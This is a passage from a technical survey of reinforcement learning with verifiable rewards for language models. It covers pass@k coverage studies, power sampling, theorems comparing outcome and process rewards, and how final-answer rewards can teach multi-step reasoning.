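Pass@256 falls slowly as pass@1 rises. Early in training, the drop in pass@256 is no larger than the differences between algorithms. In a comparison of six algorithms, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ all ended slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the test problems.

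The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On 51 consecutive programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the curves looked similar on the 18 that remained. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems it rarely solved, and for 5 of 6 on AIME. The pattern was the same on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck. Wen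 and others, whose work a later section covers, argue that scoring the reasoning as well as the answer changes the results.

Under the theorem, success rises towards 1 on prompts the base model can sometimes solve, so pass@1 should approach the base model's coverage. After 450 steps, however, pass@1 was only 42.5% on the training problems, where coverage was about 67%. On the test problems, the gap was over 40 points. These runs stopped far short of the barrier, so something other than the base model's coverage limited them.

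The theorem also doesn't predict that training will make a model stop solving problems it could solve before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds these losses on prompts that the base model solves only rarely. With few samples, the model can settle on a common wrong approach before it samples a rare correct one. Prompts beyond the base model's reach add little to the losses, because the model could barely solve them before training.

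### Counting gains and losses separately

New failures can offset new successes in an overall pass@k, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models question by question, with up to 8,192 samples on mathematics and up to 16,384 on some logic puzzles. They mainly studied ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training that its developers present as evidence that RLVR can expand what a model solves. ProRL uses GRPO with wider clipping, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy, and starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

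The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never did, and lost 175 that the base model had solved. Both solved 2,388. The excess of losses is too large to be sampling noise, because two identical models should gain and lose roughly equal numbers of rarely solved questions. The evidence is weaker for the larger models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, gained 16 questions and lost 23, a difference that chance could explain.

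Results differed widely between tasks. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, while both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Rare successes became reliable, as the theorem describes. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024. On three other tasks, including a larger graph-colouring problem, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

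Those last tasks do not necessarily breach the barrier. Wu and colleagues point out that a softmax gives every response some probability, so whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on how often one samples it. In the theory, a prompt with a success probability of $10^{-5}$ requires many samples but is not impossible. It would usually produce no success in 8,192 attempts, but a training run that generates millions of responses to similar problems could find and reinforce one.

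Supervised training from the same starting point did better on coverage than reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Gains matched or exceeded losses on all six benchmarks with supervised fine-tuning, but losses exceeded gains on four with DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% versus 36.0%), while supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% versus 55.2%). Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. Worked solutions supply correct responses that the model would not have sampled, so the factor $1/\alpha$ does not arise.

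### Better answers without training

If RLVR mostly makes existing successes more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They sample whole responses from the power distribution

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)^a,\qquad a>1,$$

which favours responses that the base model already finds likely. As *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) stresses, this is different from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next-token distribution separately.

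An example based on one in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows why. Suppose a model starts by guessing with probability 0.6 and by planning with probability 0.4. Planning leads to one answer, and guessing leads to ten equally likely ones. With $a=4$, sharpening only the first token raises the probability of guessing to 0.83. The power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete responses instead. Each guessed response has a probability of only 0.06, so the probability of planning rises to 0.995.

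Exact sampling from this distribution is intractable, so Karan and Du approximate it with a Markov chain that repeatedly proposes changes to the response. The method uses no training or checker. On single attempts, it matched a model trained with reinforcement learning and sometimes beat it.

So a higher pass@1 is weak evidence of new ability, because power sampling can produce it from the base model alone. But the result does not show that RLVR and power sampling do the same thing. Without a reward, sharpening helps only where correct responses are individually more likely than wrong ones. If a correct response has probability $10^{-6}$ and a wrong one has probability 0.01, sharpening with $a=4$ takes the correct response from 10,000 times less likely than the wrong one to $10^{16}$ times less likely. Rewards from a checker would reverse that order after the correct response is first sampled.

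### Evidence that training goes further

The case that RLVR expands what a model can solve rests on problems the base model was never observed to solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and tested them again after each epoch of ordinary RLVR. A notable share became solvable, while a growing number of other problems became unsolvable. In response to Yue and colleagues, the paper argues that a model can gain new abilities even as the total number of problems it can solve falls, because overtraining on easy problems destroys its coverage of others.

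Some of these gains would appear without any training. If a model has a 0.001 probability of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of no successes in 256 attempts, and then a 23% chance of at least one in the next 256. Chance is a harder explanation to defend for a second experiment, in which training only on problems the base model failed in all eight attempts raised overall pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Not all of these training problems were out of the base model's reach, since a model with a 0.05 probability of success fails eight times in a row 66% of the time. The result shows that the choice of training problems can determine whether coverage grows or shrinks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable curriculum takes models beyond their base.

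*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses families of synthetic programming problems, each built around a particular strategy. It reports that, under suitable training, models grok: they make no visible progress for a long time and then improve abruptly. A late jump alone does not prove that the model's initial success probability was zero. For example, when exact gradient ascent raises the success probability in the two-response model from $p_0=0.001$ to 0.5, 99% of the time passes before it reaches 0.1.

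The most detailed counter-evidence concerns the token limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released RLVR models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the reasoning models they started from, using eight samples per problem. It splits each change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the effect of answering before the tokens run out. Reliability is the effect of being right more often once finished. Reach is the RLVR model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the RLVR model did the same.

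At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Where the base model had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from solving problems more reliably. Solving problems beyond the base model's reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model solved, about five (3.5%) held up when Yang resampled them or read the solutions. For ProRL's second version, finishing within the token limit used in its training accounted for the entire gain on physics.

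Eight samples cannot identify problems that are truly out of reach, but the small figure is more convincing for this reason, because even problems that the base model solves one time in ten often count towards reach. Nearly all the models were trained mainly on mathematics, so the physics results measure transfer to another subject more than the limit of RLVR in the subject used for training.

Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and supplied the missing physical set-up in five ways. None of the five clearly beat plain RLVR on new problems. The reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on that same problem. This matches the theorem's worst case, in which prompts share no features. The run was small and does not show whether broader training would produce the transfer that *New Skills or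 Sharper Primitives?* describes.

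## Rewarding each step instead of the final answer

A model that guesses a 20-digit answer gets no credit for 19 correct digits, which is why the worst-case bound in the last section grows like $k^N$. A process reward scores each partial response, so the model could learn after one digit whether to go on. Theorists seem to disagree about how much this helps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that process rewards barely reduce the data a learner needs. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem where process rewards reduce it exponentially. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that process rewards remove the exponential dependence on response length.

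### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues study a learner with a fixed dataset of $n$ trajectories, which are sequences of $H$ states and actions that some policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ produced. The dataset includes the reward at every step under process supervision, but only the total reward, a number from 0 to 1, under outcome supervision.

Their method fills in the missing step rewards. From a class $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose sums best match the recorded totals $R_\tau$:

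$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_{\tau}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R_\tau\Big)^2 .$$

Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the completed data. If $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward function, the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is, with high probability, off by at most the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log|\mathcal R|}{n}} .$$

Here $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ visits the state and takes the action to how often $\pi_{\text{off}}$ does. Suppose $\pi_{\text{off}}$ flips a coin between two actions at each of 20 steps, $\pi$ always takes the first action, and the state records only the step number. Then $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2, although $\pi$ is $2^{20}$ (about a million) times more likely than $\pi_{\text{off}}$ to produce its one trajectory. In the worst case, learning from step rewards also requires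 data in proportion to $C_{\text{sa}}$, so the amounts of data needed for the two kinds of supervision differ only by powers of $H$. These powers can be large, since $H^3$ is a billion for 1,000 steps, and whether they are necessary is an open question.

Surprisingly, totals are enough even though errors can cancel. A fitted reward that is 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at the next matches every total, yet it could mislead a policy that takes only one of those steps. The proof rules this out with the Markov property, which says that given the current state $s$, what happens next is independent of what happened before. The variance of the total error, given $s$, is therefore the sum of the variances of the errors before and after $s$. If the totals are nearly right, both variances are small, so all common routes to $s$ have accumulated about the same error, $c(s)$. A common step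 from $s$ to $s'$ then has an error of about $c(s')-c(s)$. These differences cancel along any path of common steps, even if the whole path never occurs in the data. The new policy may take uncommon steps, but at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the old one.

In a language model, the state is the entire text so far, so different token sequences never lead to the same state. If the coin flips were tokens, $C_{\text{sa}}$ would rise from 2 to a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of coverage are essentially the same at the token level. The theorem is therefore useful for language models only when the data already cover good responses.

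### Advantages as step rewards

Final-answer checks can also produce step rewards through rollouts, which are completions sampled from a partial response. Let $p_\mu(s)$ be the chance that some policy $\mu$ completes the partial response $s$ correctly. The advantage of a token $a$ is the change it makes, $p_\mu(sa)-p_\mu(s)$. Adding up the advantages along a response $y$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p_\mu(y_{\le i})-p_\mu(y_{<i})\big]=r(y)-p_\mu(\varnothing),$$

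where $p_\mu(\varnothing)$ is the success probability of $\mu$ from the start. The sum is the final reward minus a constant, so maximising it leads to the same best policy, whichever $\mu$ supplied the advantages. Jia and colleagues prove this for general decision processes.

They also prove that using the Q-function, which here is $p_\mu(sa)$ without the subtraction, can lead to the wrong policy. For example, with graded rewards, suppose every continuation after the first token A earns 0.6, while after B one continuation in ten earns 1 and the rest earn 0. If $\mu$ chooses uniformly, summing the Q-function over both steps gives $0.6+0.6=1.2$ for A followed by anything and $0.1+1=1.1$ for B followed by its best continuation. A therefore ranks higher, although it earns 0.4 less than the best response. Summing the advantage instead gives 0.25 for A and 0.65 for B with its best continuation,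 which is the correct order.

With a 0/1 checker and a fixed response length, the response with the highest sum of Q-values is always correct as long as $\mu$ has some chance of success, because a correct ending adds more to the sum than a wrong one. When lengths vary, using Q-values as step rewards encourages padding. A filler token that leaves the chance of success at 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 under the Q-function and 0 under the advantage.

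Estimated advantages are riskier than exact ones because training may favour the few responses whose steps the estimates overrate. The theorem bounds the loss from using estimates by $2H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}}$ plus any optimisation error, where $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the mean squared error of the estimates and $C$ is larger when the data behind them cover some possible policy poorly. In text generation, each of the $k^N$ possible responses has a policy that produces it with certainty, so $C$ is at least $k^N$ and the bound is too loose to be useful.

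### Exploring with only a total

Chen and colleagues let the learner choose what to try. Their measure of difficulty, coverability, is the value of $C_{\text{sa}}$ for the best possible dataset against the worst policy in the class. It describes the environment and the policies, not any data the learner happens to have. With coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ and reward and value functions of complexity $d$, their algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in about

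$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories, up to logarithms. This is within a factor of about $H$ of a known guarantee for step rewards. The theorem assumes that the function classes contain the true reward and value functions and that a further class can represent the one-step updates of the value functions. For deterministic environments, which include text generation, a simpler algorithm drops the assumption about updates.

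The algorithm chooses the reward function and the value function together, favouring pairs that predict high reward and still fit the data. Fitting the rewards first, as in the offline method, can fail here. In the paper's example, the true rewards are 0.20 for the first step and, at the second step, 0.20 for action 1 and 0.19 for action 2. A wrong hypothesis assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to action 1 and 0.39 to action 2. Under both the true rewards and this hypothesis, choosing action 2 gives a total of 0.39. A learner that adopts the hypothesis therefore keeps choosing action 2 and never sees that action 1 gives a total of 0.40, which would refute it. An offline dataset that covered action 1 would have exposed the mistake.

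The exponential gap comes from a two-step problem in which the informative parts of the reward cancel. The set $\Theta$ contains exponentially many unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, no two of them with an inner product above $b=2/3$. One of them, $v$, is hidden. The learner picks a vector $a$ from $\Theta$, and the expected rewards of the two steps are

$$\tfrac13\big[\max(\langle a,v\rangle-b,\,0)+\langle a,v\rangle+1\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac13\big[1-\langle a,v\rangle\big].$$

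The second reward is a linear measurement of $v$. Without noise, 100 linearly independent choices of $a$ would determine $v$ in 100 dimensions. With noise, the learner needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. But the terms in $\langle a,v\rangle$ cancel in the total reward, which is 2/3 for every wrong vector and 7/9 for $v$, so a learner that sees only the total has to try vectors one at a time. For $d=100$, the construction allows about 640 million vectors.

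This does not contradict the positive theorem, because for each vector some policy reaches it with certainty, so coverability equals the number of vectors. Step rewards help here because the reward has a simple structure that is not apparent from its total.

### A checker for every prefix

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu return to the linear model with one correct response $y^*(x)$ per prompt, and give it a checker that accepts a partial response exactly when every token so far is correct:

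$$r^*(x,y_{\le i})=\mathbf 1\big[y_{\le i}=y^*_{\le i}(x)\big].$$

The update becomes

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta_t\sum_{i=1}^{N}r^*(x_t,y_{\le i})\,\nabla\log p_{w_t}(y_i\mid x_t,y_{<i}).$$

A response that goes wrong at token 13 now trains the model on its first 12 tokens. The loss is still convex because it only raises the log-probability of correct tokens, and most of the earlier proof still applies.

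Responses for the update come from a token-by-token search:

1. Sample a complete response from the current model and check it. If it is correct, use it.
2. Otherwise start again from the first position. Draw a token from an even mixture of the base model and the uniform distribution, given the tokens accepted so far, and check the extended prefix.
3. Keep the first token that passes and move to the next position, allowing up to $m$ draws at each one.

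The required $m$ depends on the least likely token of the correct response. The token-level likelihood quantile is

$$\mathcal Q^{\text{TL}}_q(\varepsilon)=\sup\Big\{\alpha:\ \Pr_x\big[\min_i q(y_i^*\mid x,y^*_{<i})\le\alpha\big]\le\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

Like the token-level coverage coefficient, this measure can be far more favourable than the whole-response version, but a single very unlikely token still makes it very poor. The uniform half of the mixture then limits the effect of such a token, because any given token turns up in about $2k$ draws.

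The theorem sets $m=2(\log N+1)\min(1/\mathcal Q^{\text{TL}},k)$, rounded up and with the quantile taken slightly below $\varepsilon$. Except on the prompts that can be ignored within the target error, each position fails with probability at most $1/(eN)$, so the whole search succeeds at least 63% of the time. For a 20-digit answer and a base model that guesses uniformly, $m$ is 80, so one search takes at most $20\times 80=1{,}600$ checks.

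As with final-answer rewards, the current model fails only about $1/\gamma^2$ times over the run, ignoring logarithms, and only a failure triggers the search. The worst-case number of reward queries is therefore

$$\frac{Nk+1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac{k^N+1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}.$$

With $k=10$, $N=20$, $\gamma=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is 2.2 million queries instead of $10^{24}$. The number of gradient steps stays at about 200,000.

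A good base model can remove the factor $k$. In a special case where all tokens of an answer are equally likely, pre-training on about 200,000 labelled examples reduces the 2.2 million queries to 400,000. But supervised training with an adaptive learning rate reaches the same error from those examples alone, up to logarithmic factors. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open whether process rewards can do better than this supervised method.

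Their synthetic experiment used answers of $N=128$ tokens, a vocabulary of $k=32$ and prompts in 32 clusters. After supervised pre-training, the correct answers for 4 of the 32 cluster centres had likelihoods below $10^{-12}$. They then ran 4,000 steps of on-policy policy gradient, with 1,024 prompts per step and without the token-by-token search. Final-answer rewards raised none of these four likelihoods, and the test error levelled off. Process rewards raised their average, and the test error kept falling.

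Final-answer rewards were almost certain to fail, because a correct answer with probability $10^{-12}$ will not appear in some 4 million samples. The model could otherwise have improved only through transfer from the remaining clusters, which did not happen even though one rule generated all the answers. A 128-token answer has a likelihood of $10^{-12}$ when its tokens have a typical probability of 0.81, so most samples begin with several correct tokens. Process rewards succeeded because they can reward those tokens.

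### Why the theorems do not conflict

The theorems are about different tasks, and they use "step reward" for different things.

| Task | What a step reward reveals | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from a fixed dataset | one part of the total | how well the data cover good trajectories |
| Exploring an unknown environment | one part of the total | coverability, or the structure of the reward |
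| Finding a rare correct string | whether the text so far is correct | the least likely token |

In the 20-digit example, the true reward is 0 for the first 19 digits and 0 or 1 for the last. If the step rewards are parts of this total, listing them separately adds no information, so outcome and process supervision are trivially equivalent. With either one, a uniformly sampled dataset needs about $10^{20}$ responses to contain the correct one, and coverability is $10^{20}$ if the policies can write any number. With the prefix checker, the learner also finds out whether success is still possible after each digit, so ten guesses per digit are enough.

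Rollouts cannot replace that information when the base model is poor. After a correct first digit, a uniform guesser still finishes correctly only once in $10^{19}$ attempts. The exact advantage of the first digit is positive, but no practical number of rollouts would detect it. A learned reward model does not remove the difficulty either. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu point out that their lower bound also counts queries to a learned model, so finding a response with a high predicted reward can still take exponentially many attempts.

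### Where accurate step rewards could come from

The process-reward theorem assumes a checker that never errs. In the theorem's setting, this checker amounts to an answer key, because anyone who can query it can find the answer step by step in at most $Nk$ checks without training a model. Real problems have many valid solutions, and "correct so far" is harder to define for them. A chain of true statements may make no progress toward a solution, and a wrong step may do little harm if the model usually corrects it.

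*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides the sources of step labels into human annotation, automated methods and mixtures of the two, which trade accuracy against scale. Monte Carlo estimation, a common automated method, samples rollouts from each partial solution and counts how many succeed. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) describes a group of methods that do this during training, which avoids the need for a separate learned reward model and reduces the policy's opportunity to exploit one. The estimates are noisy on hard problems because a few rollouts from a correct partial solution often all fail.

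Monte Carlo labels can also mark a wrong step as good because a later step repaired it (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*). This is a flaw when the labels are used to locate errors, but not when they are used as rewards, because the advantage theorem requires success probabilities, not logical validity.

Fan and colleagues train a step checker without any step labels. The checker reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. GRPO rewards only the prediction about the final answer. Training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A second version of the model rose from 63.8 to 77.7, compared with 61.7 when trained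 on Monte Carlo labels. Gains were smaller on tasks where models act as agents (from 43.7 to 49.1 for the stronger checker).

Their theory explains only part of this. It gives a lower bound on how much the model's reasoning must reveal about the step labels, but the bound cannot exceed the one bit of information in a right-or-wrong outcome. Locating the first error among ten steps, or finding that there is none, can take up to 3.5 bits.

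*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves how many labelled solutions are enough to learn a checker that reports the first faulty step. The basic guarantee covers solutions from the same source as the training examples, but policy gradient changes that source, and token-by-token search deliberately tries bad continuations. The paper also describes a stronger kind of checker that never accepts faulty reasoning, whatever its source. Learning one requires some solutions known to be correct for each training problem and a finite set of possible steps.

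For some tasks, a program can check an intermediate step directly. *LongRLVR* (2026) splits answering a question about a long document into selecting passages and then writing the answer. It proves that rewarding only the final answer gives a vanishing gradient for the selection step, and it adds a checkable reward for the selected passages. Suppose an answer needs five passages and the model selects each independently with probability 0.1. If only the full set earns a reward, the gradient for one passage's logit is $0.1^5\times0.9=0.000009$. With a separate reward for each needed passage, the gradient is 0.09.

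*PRPO* (2026) argues that training on process rewards alone can collapse prematurely, even with perfect estimates, when the algorithm subtracts the overall mean from each reward. If the steps of a correct solution score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, subtracting their mean of 0.8 penalises the last step, although the solution needs it. The advantage in Jia and colleagues' theorem subtracts the chance of success just before each step, so the advantages sum to the final reward minus a constant. *PRPO* instead shifts the step advantages by the advantage of the final outcome, which gives more credit to steps in successful responses.

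## How final-answer rewards can teach multi-step reasoning

A reward that checks only the final answer is the same for every step of a response. A pointless digression in a correct solution therefore becomes more likely, along with the step that solved the problem. Over many responses, training favors the useful step because it appears mainly in correct solutions, while the digression appears about as often in incorrect ones. Several recent theorems formalize this for models with explicit steps and identify cases in which training fails to favor the useful step.

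### Steps that raise the chance of success

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* treats a response as a series of $S$ choices. At each step the model picks one of several fixed skills, and the skill determines the next token from the text so far. Training changes only how likely the model is to pick each skill at each step, with separate parameters for every step. Let $A$ be the event that the model picks a particular skill at a particular step. The paper, which calls skills "tasks", defines the task-advantage ratio as

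$$\rho=\frac{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid A)}{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{not }A)} .$$

The algorithm is REINFORCE on correct responses only. The expected change in the skill's logit is then exactly proportional to

$$\Pr(A\mid\text{correct})\,\big(1-\Pr(A)\big)\Big(1-\frac1\rho\Big)=\Pr(A\mid\text{correct})-\Pr(A).$$

A skill becomes more likely if it is more common among correct responses than among all responses, which happens exactly when $\rho>1$. Suppose the model picks a skill half the time, and succeeds 20% of the time with it and 10% without it. Then $\rho=2$, two thirds of the correct responses contain the skill, and its logit rises in proportion to $2/3-1/2=1/6$. By Bayes' rule, the odds of finding the skill among correct responses are $\rho$ times the odds of finding it among all responses.

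The paper's convergence theorem assumes that the right skill has a ratio of at least $1+m$ at every step, for some $m>0$, and that every other skill has a ratio below 1. This must hold for the base model and for every policy that picks the right skills at least as often. If $q$ is the base model's lowest probability of picking the right skill at any step, training reaches a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ in about

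$$\Big(1+\frac1m\Big)\frac{S^2}{\min(\varepsilon,q)^2}$$

updates, up to constants and logarithms.

The number of updates grows only quadratically with the length of the solution, but the number of samples can grow much faster, because the algorithm resamples each prompt until a response passes. Suppose each wrong choice halves the chance of a correct answer. The ratio between the chances of success after a right choice and after a wrong one is then 2 at every step, regardless of the solution's length. A model that picks the right skill half the time at each of $S$ steps succeeds with probability $0.75^S$, so one success takes about 315 samples on average for 20 steps and about 3 trillion for 100.

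Some problems have no such advantage. The parity of a set of bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, is their product. Suppose the model must find the parity of a hidden subset of $d$ bits by deciding whether to include each bit. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so a right decision about one bit helps only if the other $d-1$ decisions are also right. For a base model that decides at random, a right decision about one bit makes a correct answer $1+2^{-(d-1)}$ times as likely as a wrong decision does. For 20 bits this ratio is 1.000002, so close to 1 that detecting the difference takes an enormous number of samples.

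The ratio also explains when training gets stuck in the paper's example from the section on coverage. The model writes two tokens, each 1 or 2. Two 1s always pass, two 2s pass on half the prompts, and one of each always fails. If the model writes 1 with probability $q$ at each step, it succeeds with probability $q$ after a first 1 and $(1-q)/2$ after a first 2. Starting with 1 is therefore an advantage only if $q>1/3$, and training makes 1 rarer when $q$ is below that.

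### How a rare method becomes the usual one

In the hidden-parity problem, the base model has to discover the method. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, study what happens when the pre-training data contain the method, but rarely. Their main task is to compute the parity of all $d$ input bits. A fraction $c$ of the pre-training sequences are long and contain the running products of the bits, ending with the answer, while the rest contain only the answer. For the bits $+1,-1,-1$, the long response is $+1,-1,+1$ and the short one is $+1$.

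Each token of a long response depends only on the previous token and one input bit, so a model learns this format quickly. The short format requires computing the whole product in one step, which is extremely hard to learn with gradient methods. After pre-training, the model writes a long, correct response with probability $c$ and otherwise guesses in the short format. Long responses always succeed and short ones succeed half the time, so the ratio of their success rates is 2.

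One of the algorithms they study is STaR, which samples responses, trains the model on the correct ones and repeats. If each round fits the correct responses exactly, the odds of a long response double, and

$$c_{n+1}=\frac{2c_n}{1+c_n}.$$

Starting from $c=0.1$, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Share of long responses | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy of greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
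| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 1 |

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each position. Its accuracy jumps from chance to perfect when $c$ passes 1/3. The model writes the first bit as its first token with probability $(1+c)/2$, since every long response and half the short ones begin that way. It then continues with probability $2c/(1+c)$, which exceeds one half only if $c>1/3$. Below that threshold, greedy decoding writes the first bit and stops. Greedy accuracy alone would therefore show two rounds without progress and then a sudden jump, even though the odds of a long response had doubled in every round.

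Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a series of linear predictors, one for each output position, whose features include products of the latest bit with each input bit. The number of pre-training steps is polynomial in $d$ and $1/c$, and the number of STaR rounds is of order $\log\frac{1-c}{c}$. Even with $c=10^{-6}$, the recursion passes 1/3 after 19 rounds, but during pre-training the model has to learn the long format from one example in a million. The theorem also uses a stricter reward than a final-answer reward, since it checks the entire chain of running products.

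The experiments with transformers used both kinds of reward. With 50 bits and $c=0.25$, greedy accuracy stayed at chance after more than 10 million pre-training sequences. GRPO with a final-answer reward then raised it to 100% using a tiny fraction of that many sequences. When GRPO started from a checkpoint taken too early in pre-training, responses grew longer but accuracy did not always improve. STaR became unstable when it combined a final-answer reward with a high sampling temperature.

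This gives a simple explanation for why responses grow longer during RLVR. The reward does not measure length, but training favors correct responses, and here the long ones are correct more often. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 3B after fine-tuning on GSM8K with worked solutions in only 5% of the examples. GRPO quickly raised the model's accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned only on worked solutions, and its responses grew longer as accuracy rose. Accuracy then rose further, with responses unlike those in the fine-tuning data. The recursion does not explain this later stage. The explanation also requires the model to produce some long responses before reinforcement learning begins. In the hardest multiplication experiment, with seven-digit numbers and worked calculations in 10% of the examples, the model never learned the long format during pre-training, and reinforcement learning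 failed too.

### From short problems to long ones

A model may be able to perform every individual step and still fail to put a long solution together. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen et al., 2026) analyses this case for a one-layer transformer. Given a starting state and a list of $L$ moves, the model must find the final state, much like following a deck of cards through $L$ known shuffles. One part of the network already applies a single move correctly, and training leaves it fixed. The attention layer starts with equal attention to all the moves and has to learn which one belongs to the current step.

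Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated one. Once the model clearly prefers the right move, its success probability is close to $\Delta^L$, apart from lucky guesses, and the gradient is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta).$$

The factor $\Delta^L$ makes long problems useless early in training, and $1-\Delta$ makes solved problems useless late in training:

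| $\Delta$ | $L=5$ | $L=15$ | $L=45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | $10^{-14}$ |
| 0.8 | 0.066 | 0.0070 | 0.0000087 |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.0050 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

*Values of $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$, with constants left out.*

All lengths share the same attention parameters, so progress on five-step problems raises $\Delta$ on longer ones too. By the time the gradient from the short problems fades, the next length can supply its own. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because the order from easy to hard appears without anyone scheduling it. (At any point in training, $\Delta$ is lower for longer problems, whose longer lists dilute the attention, so the real handover is later than in the table.)

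Their theorems depend on $C$, a constant that describes how sharply the fixed part of the network separates right states from wrong ones. Training on a single length up to $C$ succeeds in a number of steps polynomial in $d$, the number of possible states. Beyond $2C$, the gradient at the start is exponentially small in $L$. For a mixture of lengths in which each is $R$ times the one before, the wait between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next is of order

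$$d^{\,C-1}\ \text{if $R$ grows with $d$},\qquad\text{and at most}\qquad d^{\,\left(1-\frac{C}{C+R}\right)C-1}\ \text{if $R$ is a constant of at least 2},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor common to both. With $C=10$, the exponent is 9 for large gaps and 0.67 for $R=2$. Once success on a new length reaches 1%, it climbs to 99% comparatively quickly in either case. Large gaps therefore produce long plateaus with sudden jumps between them.

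Huang and colleagues tested the prediction with GRPO on multiplication. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when they trained it only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When they trained it only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When the training mixture included every length from three to nine digits, the lengths became learnable one after another. With only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the nine-digit problems stayed at zero. A similar contrast on Qwen3-4B-Base is harder to interpret, because the mixture with larger gaps between lengths also contained harder problems, of up to 18 digits.

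The worst-case lower bound of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu excludes this transfer between prompts. The transfer is as strong as possible here because every problem uses the same kind of step and the same rule for finding the next move. Huang and colleagues note that, in practice, hard problems may also need rare skills that easy ones never use.

Short problems help only if they require some composition. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the attention layer learns nothing from a list with a single move, because there is nothing else to attend to. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a matching result for language models trained on operations on data structures such as arrays. Training on single operations was not enough for models to learn to carry out sequences of them. Training on sequences greatly improved performance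 on those and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations.

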